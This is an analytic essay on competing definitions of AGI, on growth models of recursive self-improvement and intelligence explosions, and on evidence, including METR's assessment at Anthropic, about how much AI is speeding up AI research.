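Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the ten-ability definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, but after Astra's release he turned the discussion to the ten harder tasks in the bet. The accusation is only partly fair. The bet is older than both Astra and the Hendrycks definition, so Marcus didn't invent the tasks in response to the model. But someone with two published standards shouldn't switch to the harder one when a system looks likely to meet the easier one. The fairest reply to Huang would have been to score Astra on both.

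Enthusiasts also change the standard for AGI. If someone says in March that AGI means being able to build a billion-dollar company, then declares in September that AGI has arrived without mentioning the company, they have made the standard easier to meet, or at least impossible to check.

### One claim and several verdicts

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones published a method for comparing definitions like these, called DAF-AGI. It scores each definition on five criteria for how well it could serve as a public standard. It also sorts definitions by what they count as an achievement. He tried the method on a deliberately simple claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The verdict depended on the type of definition:

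| What the definition counts | Is the claim established? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence of replacement |
| Position in a scheme of capabilities | No |
| A profile of abilities, as in tests of people | No |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | No |
| Nothing, because "AGI" is not a useful category | No verdict |

The table only partly supports his view that more evidence about AI won't end the dispute. A system that did well at everything in the first five rows would meet all five definitions, so the choice of definition matters mainly for systems that are strong in some respects and weak in others. Current systems are like that, but later ones may not be.

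The scores need independent checking. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration alone, and he says others need to repeat the exercise. Someone else might group the definitions differently or read the performance standard more strictly. For example, "many tasks" is much easier to satisfy than the "almost all" in Chen and colleagues' definition.

The more original part of DAF-AGI is an audit of the people behind a definition. It covers who wrote the threshold, who stands to gain from it, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can verify the result, and who may change the threshold later. Aguilera Briones thinks a company's definition of AGI is less suitable as a public standard if the company profits from it, though the profit doesn't by itself make the definition wrong.

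### A contract that depended on the answer

Microsoft and OpenAI had to deal with these questions when they revised their partnership in October 2025. Under the terms they announced, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first, while its rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier.

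Such a contract can involve very large sums. Suppose a hypothetical company has revenue of $40 billion a year and owes a partner 20 percent of it until AGI arrives. A one-year disagreement over when AGI arrived would be worth $8 billion.

The panel was an improvement on letting OpenAI decide alone, because OpenAI would gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. But an independent panel still needs a definition of AGI. Experts could have verified AGI almost at once using Chen and colleagues' standard, but would have needed much longer to check the charter's. The companies have renegotiated their partnership several times, so the October 2025 terms may no longer apply.

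The next table applies a shortened version of the audit to Huang's post, the bet and the contract.

| | Huang's post | Marcus and Brundage's bet | October 2025 contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the threshold? | Nobody; the post has none | A sceptic and an optimist together | The two companies |
| Who gains if the answer is yes? | Nvidia | Brundage | OpenAI |
| Who certifies it? | Nobody | A panel of judges | A panel of experts |
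| Who can change it? | Huang, whenever he likes | Both of them, by agreement | Both companies, by agreement |

In both the bet and the contract, people with opposing interests had to agree on the rules before they knew the result. Marcus and Brundage also published their list of tasks, so outsiders can judge whether the panel has applied it properly.

### A threshold for a gradual change

Brockman's remark that AGI might be the previous model, Astra or the next one suggests that no single release will mark its arrival. Other people's dates vary more widely. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote on Leiter Reports in February that AI had already had human-level intelligence for more than two years. In April, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI thought it still had 20 to 30 percent of the way to go.

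A gradual change can still have a fixed threshold. People mature gradually and at different rates, but most countries let them vote at 18. Chen and colleagues say any exact line for general intelligence would be somewhat arbitrary. The voting age is too, but everyone knows it in advance and nobody can adjust it to suit a particular voter. Without a fixed threshold for AGI, enthusiasts can declare it has arrived after any impressive release, and sceptics can always point to something the latest system does badly.

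The main risk of fixing a threshold early is that it may leave out an important ability or include one that turns out not to matter. The people who set the threshold could revise it to correct such mistakes, but apply each revision only to systems released afterward. A system that met the old threshold would keep its result, and readers could see that the threshold had changed.

The exact threshold also matters less the faster AI improves. Suppose two people agree on a measure of general ability, but one puts AGI at 80 points and the other at 95. Their dates for AGI will be 18 months apart if the best system gains 10 points a year, but only six months apart if it gains 30. The disagreement could last much longer if one of them requires an ability that isn't improving, such as long-term memory in a model whose weights don't change.

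A contract or safety rule can set a separate threshold for each consequence instead of relying on a single date for AGI. For example, a company might stop sharing revenue once its systems could do a specified share of paid work, and have to accept outside inspectors once those systems could break into well-protected computers. OpenAI already treats cybersecurity this way. Axios reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and that the company limited the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

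## Recursive self-improvement: definitions and the strength of the feedback

Today's AI systems already do some of the work of building their successors, even if they don't count as AGI. Whether this is recursive self-improvement depends on the definition.

### Three meanings of the term

In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham describe three definitions of recursive self-improvement. The weakest covers any feedback from AI to AI development, and they list Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy among its users. A stricter definition requires AI development without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses this definition and discusses systems that can fully build their own successors. The third requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Whitfill and Cunningham attribute it to the researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues in *Lossy self-improvement*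 that friction will prevent a rapid takeoff.

The same person may use more than one definition. Jack Clark of Anthropic, quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies compounds.

The weakest kind of feedback is common. Intel has long used computers to design chips, and better chips make better computers for designing the next ones. *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes Ramez Naam's observation that this loop changed people's lives without causing a sudden takeoff. In March 2026 Karpathy let an agent adjust the training of a small language model for about two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together improved training time by about 11 percent. The agent improved AI, but Karpathy chose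 the problem, and a single 11 percent gain is not an acceleration.

AI development without people could be slow. Ajeya Cotra, whom Cunningham also quotes, uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just about keep a sector going without humans, "painstakingly limping along by themselves". An AI company that dismissed its researchers once it reached adequacy would meet the strict definition but make less progress than before.

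Growth can also be faster than exponential even if people still choose every experiment. This would happen if each improvement in AI made human researchers so much more productive that the next improvement of the same proportion came sooner.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid the term because of this confusion. They look instead for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up because of feedback from AI, even if computing power, staff and other outside inputs stop growing.

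### A model of the loop

Their analysis starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, so that A doubles when developers can reach the same result with half the computing power. Let R be research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ / A^β

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps, and is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times the effort to double the growth rate. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once the software is four times better.

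When people do all the research, progress slows unless companies keep adding researchers. Computer chips are the standard example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling transistor density took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

AI could change this by supplying the effort itself. On a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. If R therefore grows in proportion to A, the equation becomes:

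growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

Everything now depends on whether λ is larger than β. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes 12.

| λ − β | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | All the doublings together take about 41 months |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Growth stays exponential |
| −0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | Growth continues but keeps slowing |

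In the top row, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. A would then be infinite, so the model must stop being accurate before that date. In the bottom row, progress slows down even though AI does all the research, because ideas get harder to find faster than the number of AI researchers grows.

### The time round the loop

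The 41-month limit also depends on treating research as continuous. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord objects that improvements arrive in steps. An AI system has to find an improvement, test it and often train a new model before the benefit feeds back into research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time".

If the generation time never falls below a month, the loop can go round at most 41 times in 41 months. Each round adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite in that time. For A to become infinite in a finite time, the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. Loops lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a month, and so on, take two months altogether, but the total for loops lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a month, and so on, grows without limit.

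Growth can still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. If every loop takes a month and squares A, a starting value of 2 becomes 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 over four months. This eventually outgrows any exponential, yet A is finite on every date. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already distinguished explosions of this type from those that reach infinity. Ord adds that we should expect the finite type whenever the loop has a minimum length.

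The feedback loop probably has a minimum length. Ord notes that an agent might redesign its own harness in seconds, but a better way to train models takes months and a new technology for making chips can take decades. The quick loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would probably run out of improvements if nothing else changed. He thinks growth could plausibly be faster than exponential while AI shortens the loop, become exponential again at a higher speed once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

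This makes a mathematical singularity less likely, but it is not much reassurance about safety. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity, and he points out that a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would fit a decade of progress into every year.

### The intelligence-explosion argument

I. J. Good's argument of 1965 had no equations, and neither did the core of the version that the philosopher David Chalmers published in 2010. Put together, they run roughly as follows:

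1. People will build AI that is more intelligent than any person.
2. Designing AI is an intellectual activity, so that AI will be able to design AI better than itself.
3. An increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.
4. Nothing stops the process before it has repeated many times.
5. Therefore, there will be AI far more intelligent than people.

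The third premise is Chalmers's "proportionality thesis". By "far more intelligent" he means at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

None of the premises is about time, so the conclusion could be true without an explosion. If each generation is 10 percent better than the last, 25 generations produce a roughly elevenfold improvement. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the 25 generations take about nine years. If each later one takes 10 percent longer instead, they take about 98 years.

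David Thorstad, another philosopher, raises several objections, including that ideas get harder to find, which threatens the third premise. Chalmers himself considered diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to that premise, according to *Why AI may not foom*. But in the growth model, diminishing returns (a positive β) prevent an explosion only if β is at least as large as λ.

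Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have often produced only roughly linear gains in what computers can do, as in chess. A post by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, similarly calls it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess. If intelligence improved at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level, it would grow only slightly faster than linearly.

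Ord responds well to the chess example by pointing out that the result depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. This gives enthusiasts little support, because an exponential on a chart they cite could equally be a straight line on another scale.

One objection to the fourth premise is that physical limits or shortages of some input will end the process early. Physical limits certainly exist, but they may be far above human level, which would hardly reassure someone worried about the conclusion. Shortages are a more immediate problem for the premise, and they depend on how AI companies do research.

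Thorstad's most general complaint is that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs strong evidence, which its defenders haven't provided. This was a fair criticism of an argument built from definitions and analogies. Researchers now have some rough measurements of the feedback loop.

### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying three quantities:

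- **The return to research.** This is λ/β in the simple model, and they estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so they use 1.
- **The effect of software on capability.** They measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index. A doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a value of 6.5 in their equation.
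- **The effect of capability on research effort.** This is how much more research a company gets done for each extra point on the index.

Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the product exceeds 1. With the first two values fixed, each point on the index must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

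To estimate the real figure, the economists compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. The newer model scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold uplift from Claude, which works out at about 9 percent per point. The economists think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but even that figure gives the loop only a little over half the strength it needs.

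However, the economists also cite an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year. Using it would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent per point, so 9 percent would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort implies a lower return to research and therefore a higher threshold.

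An average can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold uplift had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, the return on those points would have been about 17 percent per point, above the economists' threshold. They think the return has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Naam's estimate

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is more sceptical. Using the economists' model and data from OpenAI on how much research AI can do, he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's argument that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability speeds up research less than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially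 more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

The economists' own figures imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.8 times stronger. Counting only the part of research that depends on people's work can give a range like Naam's. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour contributes a third of research effort, a fourfold uplift for staff raises total effort by a factor of only about 1.6 (the cube root of 4), and the loop has to become about 5 times stronger. With a twofold uplift, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, it has to become about 11 times stronger.

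The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much AI adds to a company's whole research effort, which nobody outside the companies can measure well. Naam's range has the same weakness as the economists' average, because the strength of the loop is changing. A loop at a fifth of the necessary strength would take about 17 years to reach the threshold if it strengthened by 10 percent a year, but under three years if it doubled every year. Naam accepts that he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

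Naam's claim that progress wasn't accelerating is already in dispute. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR has tentatively attributed about 80 percent of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that progress has sped up, but that each unit of progress now takes more research spending. Naam could accept their result and keep his main argument, because a company can speed up progress for a while by spending more, even if the feedback loop is weak.

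The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues for the opposite conclusion in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks AI research will follow mathematics because its results can also be checked, and because much of the work in both fields is persistently trying ideas from neighbouring areas, which models do well.

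This is a good reason to expect automation but a weaker reason to expect the acceleration to last. Easy discoveries run out, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that agents working alone on a piece of software often make quick gains and then stall. A new model may find more improvements, so progress could continue in bursts. Checking an idea also takes longer in AI research than in mathematics when the only way to find out whether it works on a large model is to train one.

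### Bottlenecks

Even AI systems that were excellent researchers would need computers to run experiments on. Suppose half the time on a project goes to thinking and programming and the other half to waiting for experiments. AI that does the first half ten times faster makes the whole project only about 1.8 times faster, and infinitely fast AI would only double its speed. Experiments are a large part of actual AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to the final training of models.

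Researchers might get round this by designing better experiments or learning more from small ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether extra research labour can replace computing power. Labour was a good substitute in their baseline model, but not in a second model that allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems. The study leaves the question open because it covers only four companies and the two models produced opposite results.

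Adding more agents may not help much either. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large teams working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. In the growth model, this is a claim that λ is low. A millionfold increase in effort would multiply the growth rate by 1,000 if λ were 0.5, but only by about 63 if it were 0.3.

A shortage of computing power for training could also limit the loop. Some software improvements have helped large models much more than small ones. If such improvements generally work this way, better software would eventually bring little benefit until companies built more computers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may instead have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more computing power every year. With a fixed supply, they might have found different methods.

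Data could also run short. Better filtering of training text is probably a one-time gain, and some skills may need information that nobody has written down. But AI systems can help build practice problems for later models, at least in fields where a computer can check the answers. Some researchers also think most advances in software let models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less likely.

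Bottlenecks can turn an acceleration into a temporary spurt. If a program already uses its chips at 50 percent of their maximum speed, AI can at most double its efficiency. AI might rapidly improve every part of the process that is easy to test, then have to wait for slower progress on the rest. The spurt might also be narrow, with AI getting much better at optimising software while its other abilities improve slowly.

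Money can loosen some of these limits. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computers and data. This second feedback loop already operates inside AI companies, but its speed is limited by how fast they can build data centres. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What each case would look like

The cases would leave different records if observers could watch them for long enough.

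| Case | What the record would show |
|---|---|
| Feedback too weak to sustain itself | AI speeds up research, but progress slows if computing power and staff stop growing |
| Development without people, with diminishing returns | Removing the human researchers changes little, and each doubling takes longer than the last |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Each doubling takes less time, even with computing power and staff held steady |
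| Growth towards infinity | Doublings get shorter, and the time round the loop shrinks towards zero |
| A temporary spurt | Doublings get shorter for a while, then longer |

These records look much alike early on. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the growth model puts A after six months at 1.37 times its starting level when λ − β is 0.5, 1.41 times when it is 0, and 1.46 times when it is −0.5. After two years, the figures are 5.8, 4 and 3.3, respectively. Published estimates of real software progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year, which is enough uncertainty that it could easily hide the difference.

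Outside inputs make it even harder to tell the cases apart. Companies have been roughly tripling their staff and computing power each year, so shorter doubling times could come from spending, from AI, or from both. The choice of measure also matters. Ord warns that METR's time horizon could become infinite once a system is perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR tests, even if the system still can't learn from experience.

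Even accurate measurements would not show whether the acceleration will last. If monthly growth went from 10 percent to 20 to 30 and kept rising in the same way, A would be finite on every date, even though the early figures look like the start of a singularity. Whether A ever becomes infinite depends on how the loop behaves at levels nobody has reached. Ord suggests that companies report how long their loops take, since a generation time that has stopped falling would be evidence against the most extreme forecasts.

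The best test of self-sustaining acceleration would hold outside inputs fixed. An AI company could give one research team the same people and computers for a year, let it use each new model, and see whether its improvements came faster. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for experiments more generally. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would show how far one can replace the other. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest a cheaper first step, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

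## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

How much more research a company gets done because of AI largely determines how close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself. The evidence, from weakest to strongest, is the share of code that AI writes, the amount of code each engineer produces, staff members' own estimates, controlled trials, and the rate at which the company's models improve. The last comes closest to measuring what matters, but it can't show by itself that AI caused the improvement.

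### Counting code

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code it was merging into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80 percent figure may be slightly low, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and some of the rest comes from other automatic tools.

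The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of how much it speeds up research, because it doesn't measure how long people spend on the work. If an engineer used to spend five hours writing a program and now spends one hour instructing Claude and four hours checking the result, Claude writes all the code but the program still takes five hours.

Code per engineer is a little better because it measures output. Anthropic's figure was flat from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures quantity and not quality. The company also says its staff's capacity to review code has become a bottleneck.

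Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what the eightfold increase would mean for research if the new code were as good as the old. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and starts from a standard economic formula:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If researchers produce eight times the code and the same amount of other work, the formula gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the research. The result stays close to 2.8 even if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than the formula assumes. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved time out of coding and into other work, so each hour of coding must have become far more productive to yield eight times the code. A smaller gain per hour is enough if code is a good substitute, because researchers will have spent more time coding.

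The value of the extra code matters much more. Developers in an earlier METR trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Using a middle value of 1.8 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate to about 2. Some of the new code is also barely useful. For example, METR's staff have used AI to build a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks, which nobody would have written by hand.

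But wordier code can't explain most of the increase. Kwa points out that AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, and that code per person more than tripled in the next two quarters. His central estimate is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

### Asking the staff

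Staff estimating their own output can consider things that a line count misses, such as whether the code was worth writing. The fourfold uplift that Cunningham and colleagues used comes from a poll Anthropic took in March 2026. The median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

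The meaning of "four times" is also unclear. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes several meanings. AI might be worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It might be worth as much as having four times as many employees, which is a much smaller benefit because people have to coordinate. Or it might mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which could be true mainly because people chose work that AI does quickly.

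In April, Redwood Research guessed that the figure in the first sense was only about 1.55. It also estimated that a true fourfold speed-up in labour would make AI progress 1.75 times faster. Because research needs computers as well as people, it raises the labour speed-up to the power 0.55, and 4^0.55 is about 2.15. It then attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research and one-third to larger training runs, which the speed-up doesn't affect, so the overall figure is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75.

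METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may add little to the project.

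Even the value estimates may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR was able to check the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before.

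Surveys inside AI companies have had more basic faults. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

A possible alternative is to use records of the work itself. METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. This method measures the time people spent with AI, but the time they would have needed without it is still a guess.

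### Controlled trials

A controlled trial measures AI's effect by comparing work done with and without it, rather than relying on a guess. In early 2025, METR had 16 open-source developers work on real tasks from their own projects and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but they were actually about 20 percent slower with it.

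The measured slowdown is out of date, because the models were much weaker than today's and some of the developers had little practice with them. The gap of about 40 percentage points between developers' believed and actual speed still matters for interpreting surveys, but nobody knows how to apply it to larger estimates. An estimated fourfold speedup should be corrected to 3.6 if people always overstate their speed by 0.4, but to about 2.7 if they always overstate it by half, as they did in reporting 1.2 instead of 0.8.

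METR's follow-up found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. METR thinks this is too low, because developers who expected AI to help them most were less willing to join a trial that would sometimes forbid it. If half of all developers became twice as fast and the other half 1.1 times as fast, and only the second half volunteered, the trial would measure a speedup of 1.1 when the average was 1.55. This bias has made trials less reliable as AI has become more useful.

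Even a perfect trial of this type would cover only short programming tasks. It would not show whether a company chose better experiments or finished its next model sooner.

Anthropic also tests Claude directly on research work. In one test, the model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these gains depend on how slow the original code was, so the last result doesn't mean that real training became 52 times as fast.

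Another test measures judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for Opus 4.5. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher about 42 percent of the time, which would make it a useful adviser but not yet a replacement.

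### The capabilities index

If AI speeds up research enough, models should improve faster than they used to. Measuring this requires a scale that covers both old and new models, which is hard to build because old models fail almost every question on today's tests and new models answer almost every question on the old tests correctly.

A capabilities index solves this with a method from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the version it used to build an index for mathematics:

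probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 and b is 2, a model with ability 2 answers correctly half the time, and one with ability 3 does so 73 percent of the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Models that took both an easy test and a hard one link the two tests, so models that never took the same test can be compared on the same scale. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

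Saturated tests make the index's recent scores unreliable, because a model that gets nearly everything right could have almost any high level of ability. A rise from 150 to 160 is also not necessarily as big an advance as a rise from 130 to 140. A "doubled rate of progress" means twice as many points a year on this scale, and another reasonable scale might show a different change in the rate.

Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up by April 2026 on four measures of AI capability. It fitted eight curves to the earlier data, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on Epoch's general index, its mathematics index and METR's time horizon. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models such as o3. The reasoning models improved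 two to three times as fast. Several other curves did nearly as well, so the data couldn't establish an exact growth rate.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

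Epoch AI found that AI progress accelerated around 2024, when AI was still giving researchers little help. A change in training methods was enough to double the rate of progress, so a later doubling could have a similar cause.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use.

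METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's staff didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

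METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

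The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects only one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the combined figure less reliable.

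A one-year trend also depends on only a few models, so a single model can distort it. Suppose a company normally gains 15 points a year and one exceptional model adds another 13.5. The company's gain that year is 1.9 times the usual amount, but its rate may already have returned to 15 points a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit this pattern, with Mythos Preview as the jump. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out because their scores kept climbing at the faster rate.

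The result also depends on the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, which includes the change to reasoning models. If progress ran at 10 points a year in the first half of that period and 20 in the second, the average would be 15, and continuing at 20 would look like a 1.3-fold acceleration. This could explain part of the 1.9-fold acceleration but not all, and METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the possible sources of error.

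METR's staff also saw much that they couldn't publish. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

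Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgement. That judgement carries some weight because, by Mowshowitz's account, the team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it wasn't simply confirming what it already believed. But some caution is warranted because METR's work depends on companies giving it access, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR itself said its willingness to criticise redactions could affect that access.

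### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration is due to AI. A rate of 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9, so AI's contribution is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. With that contribution alone, the rate would be 1.72, or about 1.7 times the old one. If AI had caused only half the increase, the result would be 1.45. If the true rate were 1.4 times the old one and AI had caused 80 percent of the increase, the result would be about 1.3.

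The 80 percent is the least certain number in the calculation, and METR has not published its detailed reasons for it. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This counts against a suggestion in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in scores at Mythos Preview, that Anthropic might have used more computing power than its usual trend would predict. The analysis also suggested that Anthropic might tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, and METR's finding on compute doesn't rule that out.

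Another possible cause of fast progress is a change in how companies use their computers. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the fast growth in time horizons to reinforcement learning, the rounds of training that reward correct solutions. Companies could expand it very quickly while it took up only a small share of their computing, and the article predicts that progress will slow once that share is large. Unlike outsiders, METR's staff were in a position to check this at Anthropic, because they saw separate figures for reinforcement learning and other kinds of training.

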